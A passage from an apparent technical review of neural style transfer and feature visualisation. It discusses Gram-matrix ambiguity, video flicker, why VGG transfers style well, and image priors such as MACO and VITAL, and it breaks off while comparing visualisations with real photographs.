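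Styles with the same trace can also differ greatly in how tightly they constrain the solution. For Φ<sub>1</sub>, the only non-negative solutions are the table itself and the version with the two channels swapped. For Φ<sub>2</sub>, the non-negative solutions form an arc. The most distant solutions are 2 apart in both cases, but a small change can move an image along the arc, whereas it can switch an image between the two isolated solutions only when the image is about halfway between them.

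The theorem also considers one layer at a time. A typical style loss uses five layers of VGG-19, and their Gram matrices have 305,888 distinct entries in total. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has only 150,528 values to adjust, so perfect matches may be rare, though many near-matches can still exist. The matrices don't grow with the image, so a larger image should have more freedom to vary while still matching them.

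In *Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses*, Risser, Wilmot and Barnes (2017) found that brightness and contrast drifted across textures generated by Gatys and colleagues' method, and that the drift got worse as the image got larger. For one channel, the Gram matrix divided by the number of positions is μ² + σ², where μ is the mean activation and σ is the standard deviation. The style loss constrains this sum, but μ and σ can still change if the sum stays the same. For example, a patch with an activation of 0.707 everywhere has the same Gram matrix as a patch that is half 0 and half 1. They had no general proof for correlated channels, but in numerical searches with up to 64 channels they always found a way to change the variances without changing the Gram matrix.

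Risser and colleagues added a loss that matches the whole histogram of activations in each channel. In the example with 3 and 4, this leaves only the solutions (3, 4) and (4, 3), which are just 1.41 apart. Zhang and Tang describe a common alternative to the Gram matrix, matching the mean and standard deviation of each channel, which would have the same effect here. Both losses still let activations change places, which is necessary because the brushwork has to fit a new scene. They should therefore reduce brightness drift more than the movement of brushstrokes.

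### The test with a still camera

Gupta and colleagues tested their explanation on videos of still scenes shot with a fixed camera, so the frames differed only in sensor noise and imperceptible changes in the light. They trained a fast style-transfer network for each of twelve styles, restyled every frame separately and measured the average squared difference between neighbouring frames. Styles with a larger trace flickered more. *Rain Princess*, for example, had a very high trace and flickered badly, while *The Great Wave* had a much smaller one and was steadier.

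The theory predicts this result, but other theories would too. The trace measures how strongly a painting activates the network, and a painting with strong contrasts will produce larger pixel differences whenever anything in the picture moves. The experiment also used only feed-forward networks, which do not search. They may have learned in training to switch abruptly between solutions, but the experiment did not compare the results of two searches started from nearly identical frames.

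Their remedy was to show the network its own previous output along with each new frame. During training they added a temporal-consistency loss:

$$L_{\text{time}} = \frac{1}{HW} \lVert m \odot p_{t-1} - m \odot \tilde{p}_t \rVert^2$$

The previous picture is *p*<sub>t−1</sub>, and *p̃*<sub>t</sub> is the new picture, corrected for the motion between the two frames so that each brushstroke lines up with its earlier position. The mask *m* is zero wherever one object has just covered or uncovered another, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The network needs the motion data only during training. Gupta and colleagues got exact motion data from an animated film, then tested the network on real videos.

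They compared patches of background in neighbouring frames using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images:

| Style | Network without memory | Slow optimisation with a temporal loss | Network with memory and temporal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Wave* | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| *Metzinger* | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| *Composition XIV* | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| *Mosaic* | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
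| *Rain Princess* | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The optimisation scores come from only three videos per style, because optimisation took about a minute for each frame of 512 by 512 pixels, while both networks took 0.044 seconds. On PSNR, another measure of similarity, the new network scored 0.3 to 0.6 decibels higher than the old one, but optimisation scored higher than both in four of the five styles.

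Gupta and colleagues showed workers 50 videos in each style, and a majority thought the old network flickered more in 193 cases and the new one in 26. They preferred the new network overall in 133 cases and the old one in 80. But they thought the old network matched the painting better in 114 cases and the new one in 70, so reducing the flicker may have weakened the style a little.

The temporal loss uses the previous frame to choose between the solutions that the style loss allows, so it can't help with a single photograph, and the style loss itself is as ambiguous as before. Without something like the temporal loss, the flicker remains. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) re-implemented fast style transfer in *Artistic Neural Style Transfer Algorithms with Activation Smoothing*, restyled a video frame by frame, and noted that the result was not really smooth.

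### Does VGG work because its layers are robust?

VGG is still used for style transfer. For example, *Optimization and Mobile Deployment for Anthropocene Neural Style Transfer* (2026) describes a phone system that uses it.

Mordvintsev et al. (2018) called VGG's success at style transfer a mystery in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* and listed possible reasons. VGG is large and may keep information that other networks throw away. Other networks shrink the image more aggressively, which loses spatial detail. Most newer networks also have checkerboard patterns in their gradients, which might make it harder to search for a good image. They got good pictures from a network that had otherwise failed, by searching over the image's frequencies instead of its pixels and transforming the image at random between steps.

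Nakano offered another explanation, that VGG may be worse than other networks at picking up non-robust features. Of the five types of network in Ilyas and colleagues' transfer experiment, VGG had learned the least from these invisible patterns. If so, its layers would represent a painting by features people can see, and a search that matched those layers would have to produce visible brushwork.

To test this, he ran style transfer with a standard ResNet-50 and with a robust one that had the same architecture but different weights. He tried several settings for each image and network and picked the best result by eye. The robust network gave far better pictures, close to those of VGG-19.

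Other researchers have seen similar improvements. In *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), a small ResNet-18 transferred style better after adversarial training. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021), which uses a different style-transfer algorithm, reports sharper edges and less distortion with a robust AlexNet than with an ordinary one. All of these comparisons rely on looking at example images.

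Even after adversarial training, the robust ResNet's pictures were noisier than VGG's, and the noise was more obvious when the search started from random pixels. Nakano suspected that the ResNet's strides or max pooling caused the noise. He had replaced max pooling with average pooling in VGG, as Gatys and colleagues did, so the comparison may have favoured VGG.

AlexNet was a bigger problem for Nakano's idea. In published tests, VGG was slightly more robust than ResNet, but AlexNet was more robust than both, and it had a reputation for being bad at style transfer. He concluded that robustness might be enough for good style transfer without being the reason VGG succeeds.

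Ilyas and colleagues, in their reply to Nakano, found that AlexNet does work if the style loss uses its early layers, although the pictures have checkerboard patterns. They also found that the choice of network for the content loss hardly matters. An ordinary ResNet does that job perfectly well, provided another network supplies the style loss. This pointed to the particular layers in the style loss, whose robustness can differ from that of the final prediction. They measured it with a ratio:

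$$R(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x_1}\big[\max_{x'} \lVert f(x') - f(x_1) \rVert_2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x_1, x_2}\big[\lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2) \rVert_2\big]}$$

Here *f* gives the activations of one layer, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are random photographs, and *x'* can be any image within a small distance of *x*<sub>1</sub>. *R* divides the furthest a tiny change to a photograph can move the activations by the usual distance between the activations of two photographs, so a low value means a robust layer. If *R* is 1, an invisible change can move the activations as far as replacing the photograph with an unrelated one. A search might then match much of the painting's Gram matrix without adding visible brushwork.

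The early layers of VGG and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet. Ilyas and colleagues then tried style transfer with one layer at a time. It worked with the early layers of VGG and AlexNet but failed with their later, less robust ones. With the robust ResNet, even the last layer alone transferred some style.

This explanation is better than Nakano's because it accounts for AlexNet, but it is based on four networks and on pictures judged by eye. Early layers also respond to colours and small strokes, which may be easier to transfer however robust the layer is. The robust ResNet's last layer is the best evidence that depth alone doesn't explain the results.

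VGG is also vulnerable to attack. In *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) altered photographs slightly to push one layer's activations as far as possible from their original values. The photographs they made with VGG fooled a different classifier more often than those made with AlexNet or SqueezeNet, and the most effective VGG layer was in its third block, a depth that style losses often use. They did not compare VGG with ResNet in this experiment or measure *R*. But attacks on VGG's layers would be unlikely to transfer so well if VGG picked up few of the fragile patterns that networks share.

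Theory gives little help in deciding whether ResNet or VGG is more robust. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) derives an upper limit on how fast each network's output can change, and concludes that the limit grows more slowly with depth for ResNet, which would make it more robust. But each residual block multiplies the limit by 1 plus the product of its weight norms, so the limit grows more slowly only if those weights are small enough. The limit also describes the worst case for the final output, whereas style transfer uses intermediate layers.

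### Or because its activations are even?

In *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021) started from the fact that a VGG with random weights transfers style about as well as a trained one, while a ResNet with random weights fails completely. Training does not easily explain this difference, so they looked for the cause in the architecture.

They varied the filter sizes, the depth, the number of channels, the normalisation and the way the network shrinks the image. Most of these made little difference compared with residual connections, which add a block's input back to its output:

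$$F_l = \text{ReLU}\big(F_{l-1} + R(F_{l-1})\big)$$

*F*<sub>l</sub> is the output of block *l*, and *R* now stands for the convolutions inside the block. When Wang and colleagues removed the residual connections from a ResNet-50 with random weights, its pictures came much closer to those of a random VGG. They brought them closer still by using small filters, simpler blocks and max pooling between stages. When they put the residual connections back into this VGG-like network, it produced the worst pictures of all.

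Wang and colleagues' explanation is that residual connections make activations peaky, meaning that a few are huge and the rest are close to zero. *F*<sub>l−1</sub> is never negative because it has passed through a ReLU. If *R* is positive, a large activation grows larger, and only a large negative *R* can shrink it much. They argue that a network may be unable to produce a large negative value in one channel without producing large positive values in others, so peaks keep reappearing elsewhere. They saw this pattern when they followed a small sample of activations through the layers.

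Normalised entropy measures the peakiness of activations. It is 1 if all activations are equal and close to 0 if one dominates. Across ten paintings, entropy fell with depth in the random networks with residual connections and stayed fairly constant in those without.

Peaks matter because the style loss squares its errors. Suppose a Gram matrix has one entry of 1,000 and a hundred entries of 10. An error of 10% in the large entry adds 100² = 10,000 to the loss. Leaving out all hundred small entries adds 100 × 10², which is also 10,000. Fine-tuning one dominant pattern can therefore lower the loss as much as reproducing all the others, and much of the painting's style may be missing from the picture.

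Redesigning the ResNet could avoid this, but when Wang and colleagues moved the point where the residual connection joins, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76% to 62%. Instead, they left the network alone and passed each layer's activations through a softmax before computing the content and style losses, which shrinks the peaks relative to everything else. They then showed people pairs of pictures and asked which looked more like the painting. The table gives the share who chose the softmax version.

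| Network | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 65.3% | 89.3% |
| Wide ResNet | 67.7% | 94.6% |
| VGG-19 | 51.7% | 55.7% |

The softmax made little difference to VGG, whose activations were already even. A trained ResNet-50 with the softmax also beat an ordinary VGG-19, with 66.7% of the choices. So the softmax does help ResNet, at least in resemblance to the painting, which is all that people judged.

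It is less clear that the softmax works by flattening the peaks. Multiplying all activations by a small constant leaves a peak as dominant as before, yet Wang and colleagues mention that this also helps. Li and colleagues confirmed this with a constant of 0.001, which did about as well as the softmax and two other functions that do flatten peaks.

Multiplying the activations by a constant *k* multiplies the content loss by *k*² and the style loss by *k*⁴. If every layer in both losses is scaled by the same *k*, this can only change the balance between the two losses, apart from numerical effects on the optimiser. If only some layers are scaled, the balance between layers also changes. Normalised entropy would hide this, because Wang and colleagues compute it from a softmax, whose outputs become more even whenever all its inputs shrink by the same factor.

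Some of the improvement may therefore come from better weights on the losses. Nakano's experiment is evidence against this, since he tuned the settings for each picture and the ordinary ResNet still did badly. But he searched only a small range of settings, and Li and colleagues' constant can shift the balance by a factor of a million.

### What random weights can show

Studies disagree about whether untrained networks can produce textures and transfer style. Gatys and colleagues reported that random weights fail to produce interesting textures. *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) challenged this with shallow, untrained networks. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (He, Wang and Hopcroft, 2016) produced both textures and style transfer with an untrained VGG. Wang and colleagues object that these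 weights were not truly random, because the method drew several sets for each layer and kept the one that best reconstructed the target image. Their own networks used a single random draw.

*GramStatTexNet* (2026) generates textures without a classifier. It uses a fixed bank of filters to split an image by scale, orientation and colour, then generates textures by matching the Gram matrix of the filter outputs. So a Gram matrix can capture texture without features learned from labelled photographs.

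An untrained ResNet has not learned any non-robust features, so they cannot be why style transfer fails with it. This is the strongest argument against Nakano's original explanation. It is weaker against the version based on *R*, because an untrained layer can also be sensitive to tiny changes, and the architecture may determine how sensitive. Wang and colleagues did not measure *R* in their random networks.

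Their own explanation also doesn't account for Nakano's robust ResNet-50, which kept all its residual connections and still worked. Adversarial training might make activations more even, which would reconcile the two accounts, but neither group tested this.

A larger comparison casts doubt on the residual-connection account. An, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Is Bigger Always Better*, ran Gatys and colleagues' original method with 28 trained networks on 1,092 pairs of photographs and artworks. Judged by eye, the best results came from four versions of VGG, ResNet-18, ResNet-34, GoogLeNet, Inception-v3 and MobileNetV2. They then collected 2,072 rankings of five of these networks. Five equally good networks would each have an average rank of 3, and the actual averages ranged from 2.88 for GoogLeNet to 3.06 for ResNet-34, with VGG-19 at 2.99.

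ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2 all have residual connections, so they cannot be enough on their own to ruin style transfer in a trained network. ResNet-34 also has the strided filters that leave gaps in the gradient, so the checkerboard explanation is less convincing too.

ResNet-50 was not among the best networks. Unlike ResNet-34, it uses "bottleneck" blocks, which reduce the number of channels before filtering them, and these might be part of the problem. But Wang and colleagues' worst network had the simpler blocks of ResNet-34, residual connections and random weights. Training may therefore partly fix the problem in some networks. An and colleagues didn't measure peakiness or robustness, so we can't tell from their results how it would do so.

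### What tests since 2025 have found

Two studies from 2026 are relevant to this question but don't settle it. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) generated textures with twelve trained networks, including AlexNet, two VGGs and five ResNets. Some networks gave visibly better textures than others. They also tested whether the Gram matrices grouped 5,640 photographs of textures as people do. The best grouping captured about 2.7 of a possible 5.5 bits of information about the human categories, so the Gram matrix misses a good deal of what people see in a texture, whichever network it comes from.

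In the ResNets, they took the activations from inside a block, straight after a normalisation step and before the residual connection adds the block's input back. This is before the point where Wang and colleagues say the peaks grow, and normalisation would already have evened out the scale of the channels. The experiment therefore cannot show whether peaks do any harm.

The other study, *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026), compared VGG-19 with three vision transformers, which also have residual connections. The transformers' activations were so extreme that the researchers had to clip them before the analysis, while VGG-19's needed no clipping. This looks like the contrast Wang and colleagues described, but de Paolis and colleagues attribute the extreme activations to the attention mechanism, which ResNets lack. They also did not use the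 transformers for style transfer.

A more decisive test would measure *R* and peakiness in ResNet-34, an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust ResNet-50, then compare their pictures after tuning the loss weights for each network over a wide range. If the robust ResNet-50 made good pictures with activations as peaky as the ordinary one's, peaks could not be the main cause of the failure. Robustness could not be necessary for good pictures if ResNet-34 made them with style layers as fragile as those of the ordinary ResNet-50.

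## Why does feature visualisation need restrictions on the image?

Feature visualisation searches for an image that makes a chosen unit as active as possible. This search, called activation maximisation, usually ends in noise if nothing restricts the image. Researchers therefore add an image prior, a penalty or restriction that keeps the image close to natural ones. The image still contains invisible patterns if the prior is weak, but a strong prior can add content that has nothing to do with the network.

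### What an unrestricted search finds

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues report that carefully tuning the step size does not remove the noise. A long enough search tends to show some of what the unit detects, but high-frequency patterns, which change from one pixel to the next, still dominate the image. They link these patterns to adversarial examples because the search seems to activate the unit in ways that never occur in real life. Unlike an adversarial attack, activation maximisation does not limit the total change to the image.

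Strong activation alone cannot distinguish a good picture from noise. CLIP, for example, reduces a colour image of 150,528 numbers to 512, so a great many images must have almost the same output. Fort and Whitaker (2025) point out in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* that these images include both recognisable pictures and noise, and that a search over pixels typically ends in the noise.

The search can also push activations far above their usual level. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimised a picture for a network that predicts brain activity. The picture activated the model's face area about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) visualised a channel of an image generator whose activation normally lies between 3 and 5. The search raised it to 14.3 with a jumble of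 fur, eyes and paws. An extreme activation is therefore poor evidence that a picture shows what the unit responds to in ordinary use.

The safest way to get natural images is to collect the photographs that activate the unit most, rather than optimise an image. But photographs also show whatever usually accompanies the cause of the activation, such as the grass behind a dog. Olah and colleagues prefer optimisation because it can separate the cause from things that merely occur with it. The restrictions they describe lie between unrestricted optimisation and using only real photographs.

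### Penalties and random shifts

The most direct remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. For a grey image with *H* rows and *W* columns, the total variation is

$$R_{\text{TV}}(x) = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{i,j} \big( |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}| \big)$$

and the search maximises *J*(*x*) − λ*R*<sub>TV</sub>(*x*), where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Take an image of 224 by 224 pixels. A checkerboard that moves each pixel up or down by one brightness step is nearly invisible, but neighbouring pixels differ by 2/255, so its total variation is about 0.016. A single sharp edge from black to white, running from top to bottom, has a total variation of only 0.004. The penalty therefore discourages the invisible pattern more than the obvious edge.

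Penalising total variation also discourages real detail. Black and white stripes eight pixels wide have a total variation of 0.12, nearly eight times that of the checkerboard, so a strong penalty could remove the stripes from a zebra. Blurring the image after every step has a similar drawback. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but keeps its edges, helps a little.

Random transformations work differently. Before each step, the method shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly, so that over many steps the search maximises the average score:

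$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\, J(\tau(x)) \,\big]$$

Here τ is a random transformation. A shift of one pixel turns a checkerboard into its negative. If the score is linear, the checkerboard raises it after half of the shifts and lowers it by the same amount after the rest, so its average effect is zero. A dog's eye still looks like an eye after the same shift. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. *SALVE* (2025) still combines random transformations with total variation and a penalty on large pixel values.

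### Changing the coordinates of the search

An image is also a sum of waves, from broad gradients of light to the finest texture, and the Fourier transform computes how much of each wave it contains. Instead of adjusting pixels, the search can adjust numbers *z*<sub>k</sub>, from which it computes the amount of each wave as *w*<sub>k</sub>*z*<sub>k</sub>. The fixed weight *w*<sub>k</sub> is large for broad waves and small for fine ones. By the chain rule, one step of plain gradient ascent on *z*<sub>k</sub> changes the amount of wave *k* in the image by

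$$\eta \, w_k^2 \, \frac{\partial J}{\partial \hat{x}_k}$$

where *x̂*<sub>k</sub> is that amount. Suppose *w*<sub>k</sub> is 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of cycles across the image. For the same gradient, a wave with 100 cycles then grows 10,000 times more slowly than a wave with one. Adam, the optimiser that Olah and colleagues used, evens out the gradients, so the ratio is closer to 100.

This is only a change of coordinates. Every image is still available and has the same score, so the best images are also the same. What changes is which of them the search reaches. Let *a* be the strength of a smooth pattern and *b* the strength of a fine one, and suppose that

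$$J(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a^2 + b^2) - \tfrac{1}{4}(a^4 + b^4) - a^2 b^2$$

This function has equally high peaks at (1, 0), where the image contains only the smooth pattern, and at (0, 1), where it contains only the fine pattern. Starting from (0.1, 0.2), gradient ascent with small steps ends at (0, 1). If *a* moves 100 times as fast, gradient ascent ends at (1, 0) instead. A penalty would change *J* itself and could move the peaks.

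Olah and colleagues got much better pictures when they optimised the image in Fourier coordinates, but they could not tell whether the new coordinates led the search to different peaks or just made it faster. Their pictures kept improving as they greatly increased the number of steps, so the search had not finished.

Fort and Whitaker changed the coordinates in another way. They built the image from layers of every size, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224:

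$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \tanh\Big( \sum_{r} \text{resize}(P_r) \Big)$$

Each layer *P*<sub>r</sub> has *r* by *r* pixels and is stretched to full size. Changing a low-resolution layer alters large areas of the image at once, so broad shapes form quickly. Fort and Whitaker used this method to make pictures that matched a caption according to three CLIP vision transformers. Optimising the pixels directly produced noise. Shifting the image randomly, adding noise and using all three networks produced some structure, and the layers then made the picture coherent. Some other CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. Fort and Whitaker judged most of these results by eye, and part of the style came from prompts they had added, such as "volumetric lighting". *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) later used the method to avoid patterns that exploit a single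 network.

### Fixing the frequencies

Leaving the noisy peaks in place becomes a problem in newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) used the Fourier method to visualise 1,000 classes of a vision transformer. The pictures had much more high-frequency content than real photographs. Pictures made from VGG did not have this excess, and the paper found that no number of random transformations removed it for modern networks.

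Their own method, MACO, separates the magnitude of each wave, which is its strength, from its phase, which determines where its crests fall. It sets every magnitude to the average *r* over real photographs and searches only over the phases φ:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big( r \, e^{i\varphi} \big)$$

The inverse Fourier transform, *ℱ*<sup>−1</sup>, turns the waves back into pixels. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so the search can still produce recognisable objects. MACO rules out some images, including any with more fine detail than an average photograph, whereas a change of coordinates rules out none.

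But an average photograph contains some fine detail, and the search can arrange it into patterns that mean nothing to people. MACO therefore also needs random crops and added noise. Fel and colleagues removed these one at a time on FlexiViT, a vision transformer. They measured realism by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a network's activations on two sets of images, so a lower FID means the generated images are more like real photographs.

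| Version of MACO | Class score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| With crops and noise | 5.05 | 208 |
| Without crops | 8.18 | 299 |
| Without crops or noise | 11.7 | 325 |

The less natural pictures had the higher scores, even though all of them had natural frequencies.

MACO did better than the Fourier method on every measure. For an ordinary vision transformer, MACO's FID was 242 and the Fourier method's was 258 (lower is better). Six other classifiers recognised the intended class in 48% to 84% of MACO's pictures and in 25% to 62% of the Fourier pictures. FID measures realism but not faithfulness, which is how well a picture matches what the network computes. Testing the pictures on other classifiers helps to rule out patterns that only one network responds to, but a picture that faithfully showed something peculiar to one network would also score badly.

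Fel and colleagues came closer to measuring faithfulness in a study with 174 people. Participants looked at visualisations of a unit, then saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and guessed which copy would activate the unit more. People who saw MACO's pictures did significantly better than those who saw the Fourier pictures. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than people who saw no visualisations. The vision transformer was harder to understand than ResNet-50 or VGG-16. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that a picture may need unnatural frequencies to reveal a misleading feature that the network has learned.

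Other tools now include MACO. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses it to visualise the units that contribute to a prediction.

### Starting from a real photograph

A search tends to end at a peak near its starting point, so the starting image can act as a prior. Szokalski and Modrzejewski found a suitable starting image essential when they visualised features inside Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Without one, every search in their tuning tests ended in noise, even with the usual remedies. They generated their starting images in Stable Diffusion itself, with the feature strengthened, so some of the final content may come from the starting images. They judged the results only by eye.

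*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph *x*(0) and exaggerates whatever activates the chosen unit. It maximises

$$J(\tau(x)) - \lambda \, \big\lVert f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x(0))) \big\rVert$$

where *f*<sub>ℓ</sub> gives the activations in layer ℓ of the network. Both images go through the same random transformation τ. The choice of layer matters a great deal. If the penalty measures distance in pixels, the result is faint patterns all over the image, much like an ordinary attack. In a very late layer, the penalty permits hallucinated objects. An early layer works best, perhaps because its edge detectors amplify faint pixel patterns and so make them costly.

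The study checked whether the network processes these images naturally by comparing their activations in every layer with those of real photographs of the same class. The activations for accentuated images correlated with those for the photographs even more closely than the photographs' activations did with each other, while those for ordinary feature visualisations correlated poorly. This tests faithfulness better than FID does, but it isn't independent of the method, because the method's penalty also keeps activations close to those of a real photograph.

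The results from human participants are weaker. Participants predicted which of two similar images would activate a unit more. They were right 58.4% of the time after seeing accentuated images, 55.9% after seeing strongly activating photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. The study reports a p-value of 0.021 in favour of accentuation, which is hard to reconcile with its standard errors of about 5 percentage points.

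Accentuation can also add something that was not in the original image. In one example, the search made a photograph of an iguana look more like a school bus, although the iguana had strongly suppressed the network's school-bus score. The change shows what would raise the score, but a viewer could easily mistake it for something the network had already detected in the iguana. The suggested remedy is to hide the parts of the new image that a saliency map marks as unimportant, but the result then depends on the saliency map.

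### Matching the statistics of real images

VITAL, which Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, introduced, gives up on maximising activation. To visualise a class, it takes 50 photographs of that class and searches for an image with a similar distribution of activations in several layers. For each channel, it sorts the activations from largest to smallest and minimises

$$\frac{1}{P} \sum_{k=1}^{P} \big( a_{(k)} - r_{(k)} \big)^2$$

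Here *P* is the number of positions, *a*<sub>(k)</sub> is the new image's *k*th largest activation and *r*<sub>(k)</sub> is the average *k*th largest activation in the photographs. The idea comes from style transfer, where Risser and colleagues used a similar histogram loss. Matching the photographs' activations discourages repetition, because an image covered in dog noses would have too many large activations in a channel that detects noses.

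For a unit inside the network, VITAL's reference images are the patches of photographs that activate that unit most. VITAL also weights each activation by an estimate of how much that activation contributes to the unit. This helps keep irrelevant background, such as grass, out of the visualisation of a unit that responds to dogs' ears.

The table shows the share of class pictures that the visualised network and CLIP each assigned to the right class. The photographs used for comparison had already been classified correctly.

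| Network | Classified by | Fourier | MACO | VITAL | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Same network | 21.3% | 29.4% | 99.9% | – |
| | CLIP | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ViT-L-16 | Same network | 25.3% | 44.3% | 99.8% | – |
| | CLIP | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | Same network | 17.0% | 24.9% | 89.6% | – |
| | CLIP | 10.3% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

ViT-L-16 and ViT-L-32 are vision transformers, so the method isn't limited to convolutional networks. But its pictures of some classes for ViT-L-32, such as scorpion and water snake, were hard to recognise. CLIP recognised VITAL's pictures for ViT-L-16 more often than it recognised real photographs, which suggests that typical examples of a class score higher on this measure.

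MACO scored surprisingly low in Görgün and colleagues' tests. ResNet-50 recognised only 29.4% of the pictures that MACO made for it, whereas in Fel and colleagues' tests, other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of the pictures that MACO made for a ResNet. The networks and image sizes were different, but some of VITAL's lead may come from how Görgün and colleagues set up MACO.

Another test added 20 images from outside the class to the reference photographs. ResNet-50 still recognised 99.9% of the resulting pictures, but CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, and the FID rose from 59 to 113. The pictures changed considerably without changing ResNet-50's classification, so much of what people see in them depends on the reference photographs.

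A more direct test of faithfulness is whether a generated picture activates the unit it is meant to show. For 90 units inside ResNet-50, Görgün and colleagues compared generated pictures with the 50 real images that activated each unit most. The chance that a generated picture activated the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen one of these images was 56% for VITAL, 31% for the Fourier method and 26% for MACO. So the Fourier method and MACO, which both try to maximise activation, usually produced pictures that activated the unit less than these real images did.

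In a study using the covered-photograph task, 42 people answered correctly 95.2% of the time with VITAL's pictures of inner units, 88.9% with MACO's and 87.3% with the Fourier method's. The study covered only nine units. It also had no comparison group that saw no pictures, so it is unclear how much any of the methods helped.

### Learned generators and the cost of realism

The strongest priors come from networks trained to generate images. A generator *G* turns a short code *z* into a realistic picture, and the search looks for the *z* that maximises *J*(*G*(*z*)). Olah and colleagues say that learned priors give the most photorealistic results, but that it may be unclear what came from the prior and what came from the network being studied. Suppose a unit responds only to wheels. A generator trained on photographs might draw a whole car, because wheels in photographs are usually attached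 to cars, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cars.

*Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to arrange CLIP's image codes by how strongly the images activate a target. The method then moves a photograph's code towards the high-activation end and passes the result to a diffusion model. This avoids a separate search for each picture. For each of seven human brain regions, the pictures had a better FID, a measure of realism, than those of an earlier method. The predicted increase in activation was larger in three regions, smaller in three and the same in one, so more realistic pictures did not reliably produce stronger predicted activation.

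Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, express the trade-off as a formula. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of image *x* among natural images and *s*(*x*) the activation it causes. They look for the distribution of images that stays as close as possible to *p* while reaching a required average activation. The answer is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

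where β grows with the activation required. If β is zero, *q* gives ordinary natural images that say nothing about the unit. Now suppose a noise image is *e*<sup>1000</sup> times less probable than a photograph but raises the activation by 10 more. The noise becomes the more probable of the two once β exceeds 100.

The formula also shows that using a simple penalty means making an assumption about images. Maximising *s*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*) is the same as finding the most probable image when *p*(*x*) is proportional to *e*<sup>−λR(x)</sup> and β is 1. Using a total-variation penalty therefore amounts to assuming that smooth images are the most natural.

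Zhou and colleagues used a diffusion model for *p* and added the gradient of the activation at each denoising step. They compared their method with MACO on 100 features of a convolutional version of DINOv3, a network trained without labels, at nearly equal average activations (16.2 and 16.5). Four people rated how clearly each set of pictures showed a shared concept, from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92 and MACO averaged 1.92.

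The clearer pictures produced about the same activation as the less clear ones. But the ratings measure clarity, and a clear picture can still be misleading. The diffusion model might draw a wing while the gradient adds an invisible texture that causes most of the activation, and neither the activation nor the ratings would reveal this. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the related danger that a prior based on natural images may favour natural-looking content and miss unnatural patterns that the network relies on.

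## Do feature visualisations show how a network treats real images?

People usually want a feature visualisation to help them predict how part of a network will respond to ordinary photographs, but even a clear one may not. Researchers have compared how visualisations and photographs activate the rest of the network, and have tested whether seeing visualisations improves people's predictions. Visualisations help somewhat, but in most tests a few well-chosen photographs help at least as much.

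### Do visualisations and photographs activate the same units?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), using an unmodified Inception-V1, a 2014 classifier also known as GoogLeNet. They visualised its class scores because it is clear what a crocodile score, for example, should detect. If a crocodile visualisation raises that score for the same reasons as a photograph of a crocodile, the two images should activate many of the same units in earlier layers.

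They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations of each, and compared them with photographs that the network classified correctly. In each layer they calculated the Spearman correlation between the activations for two images, which is 1 if both images rank the activations in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They then rescaled the result:

$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

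Here ρ<sub>vis</sub> is the average correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class, ρ<sub>same</sub> is the average between photographs of the same class, and ρ<sub>diff</sub> is the average between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means visualisations resemble photographs of their class as closely as those photographs resemble each other. A score of 0 means they resemble them no more closely than photographs of two different classes resemble each other.

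The similarity score stayed near 0 for the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In many early and middle layers, crocodile photographs were no more similar to crocodile visualisations than to photographs of flowers, dogs or pizza. The rise near the end is expected, because the search works directly on the network's final score.

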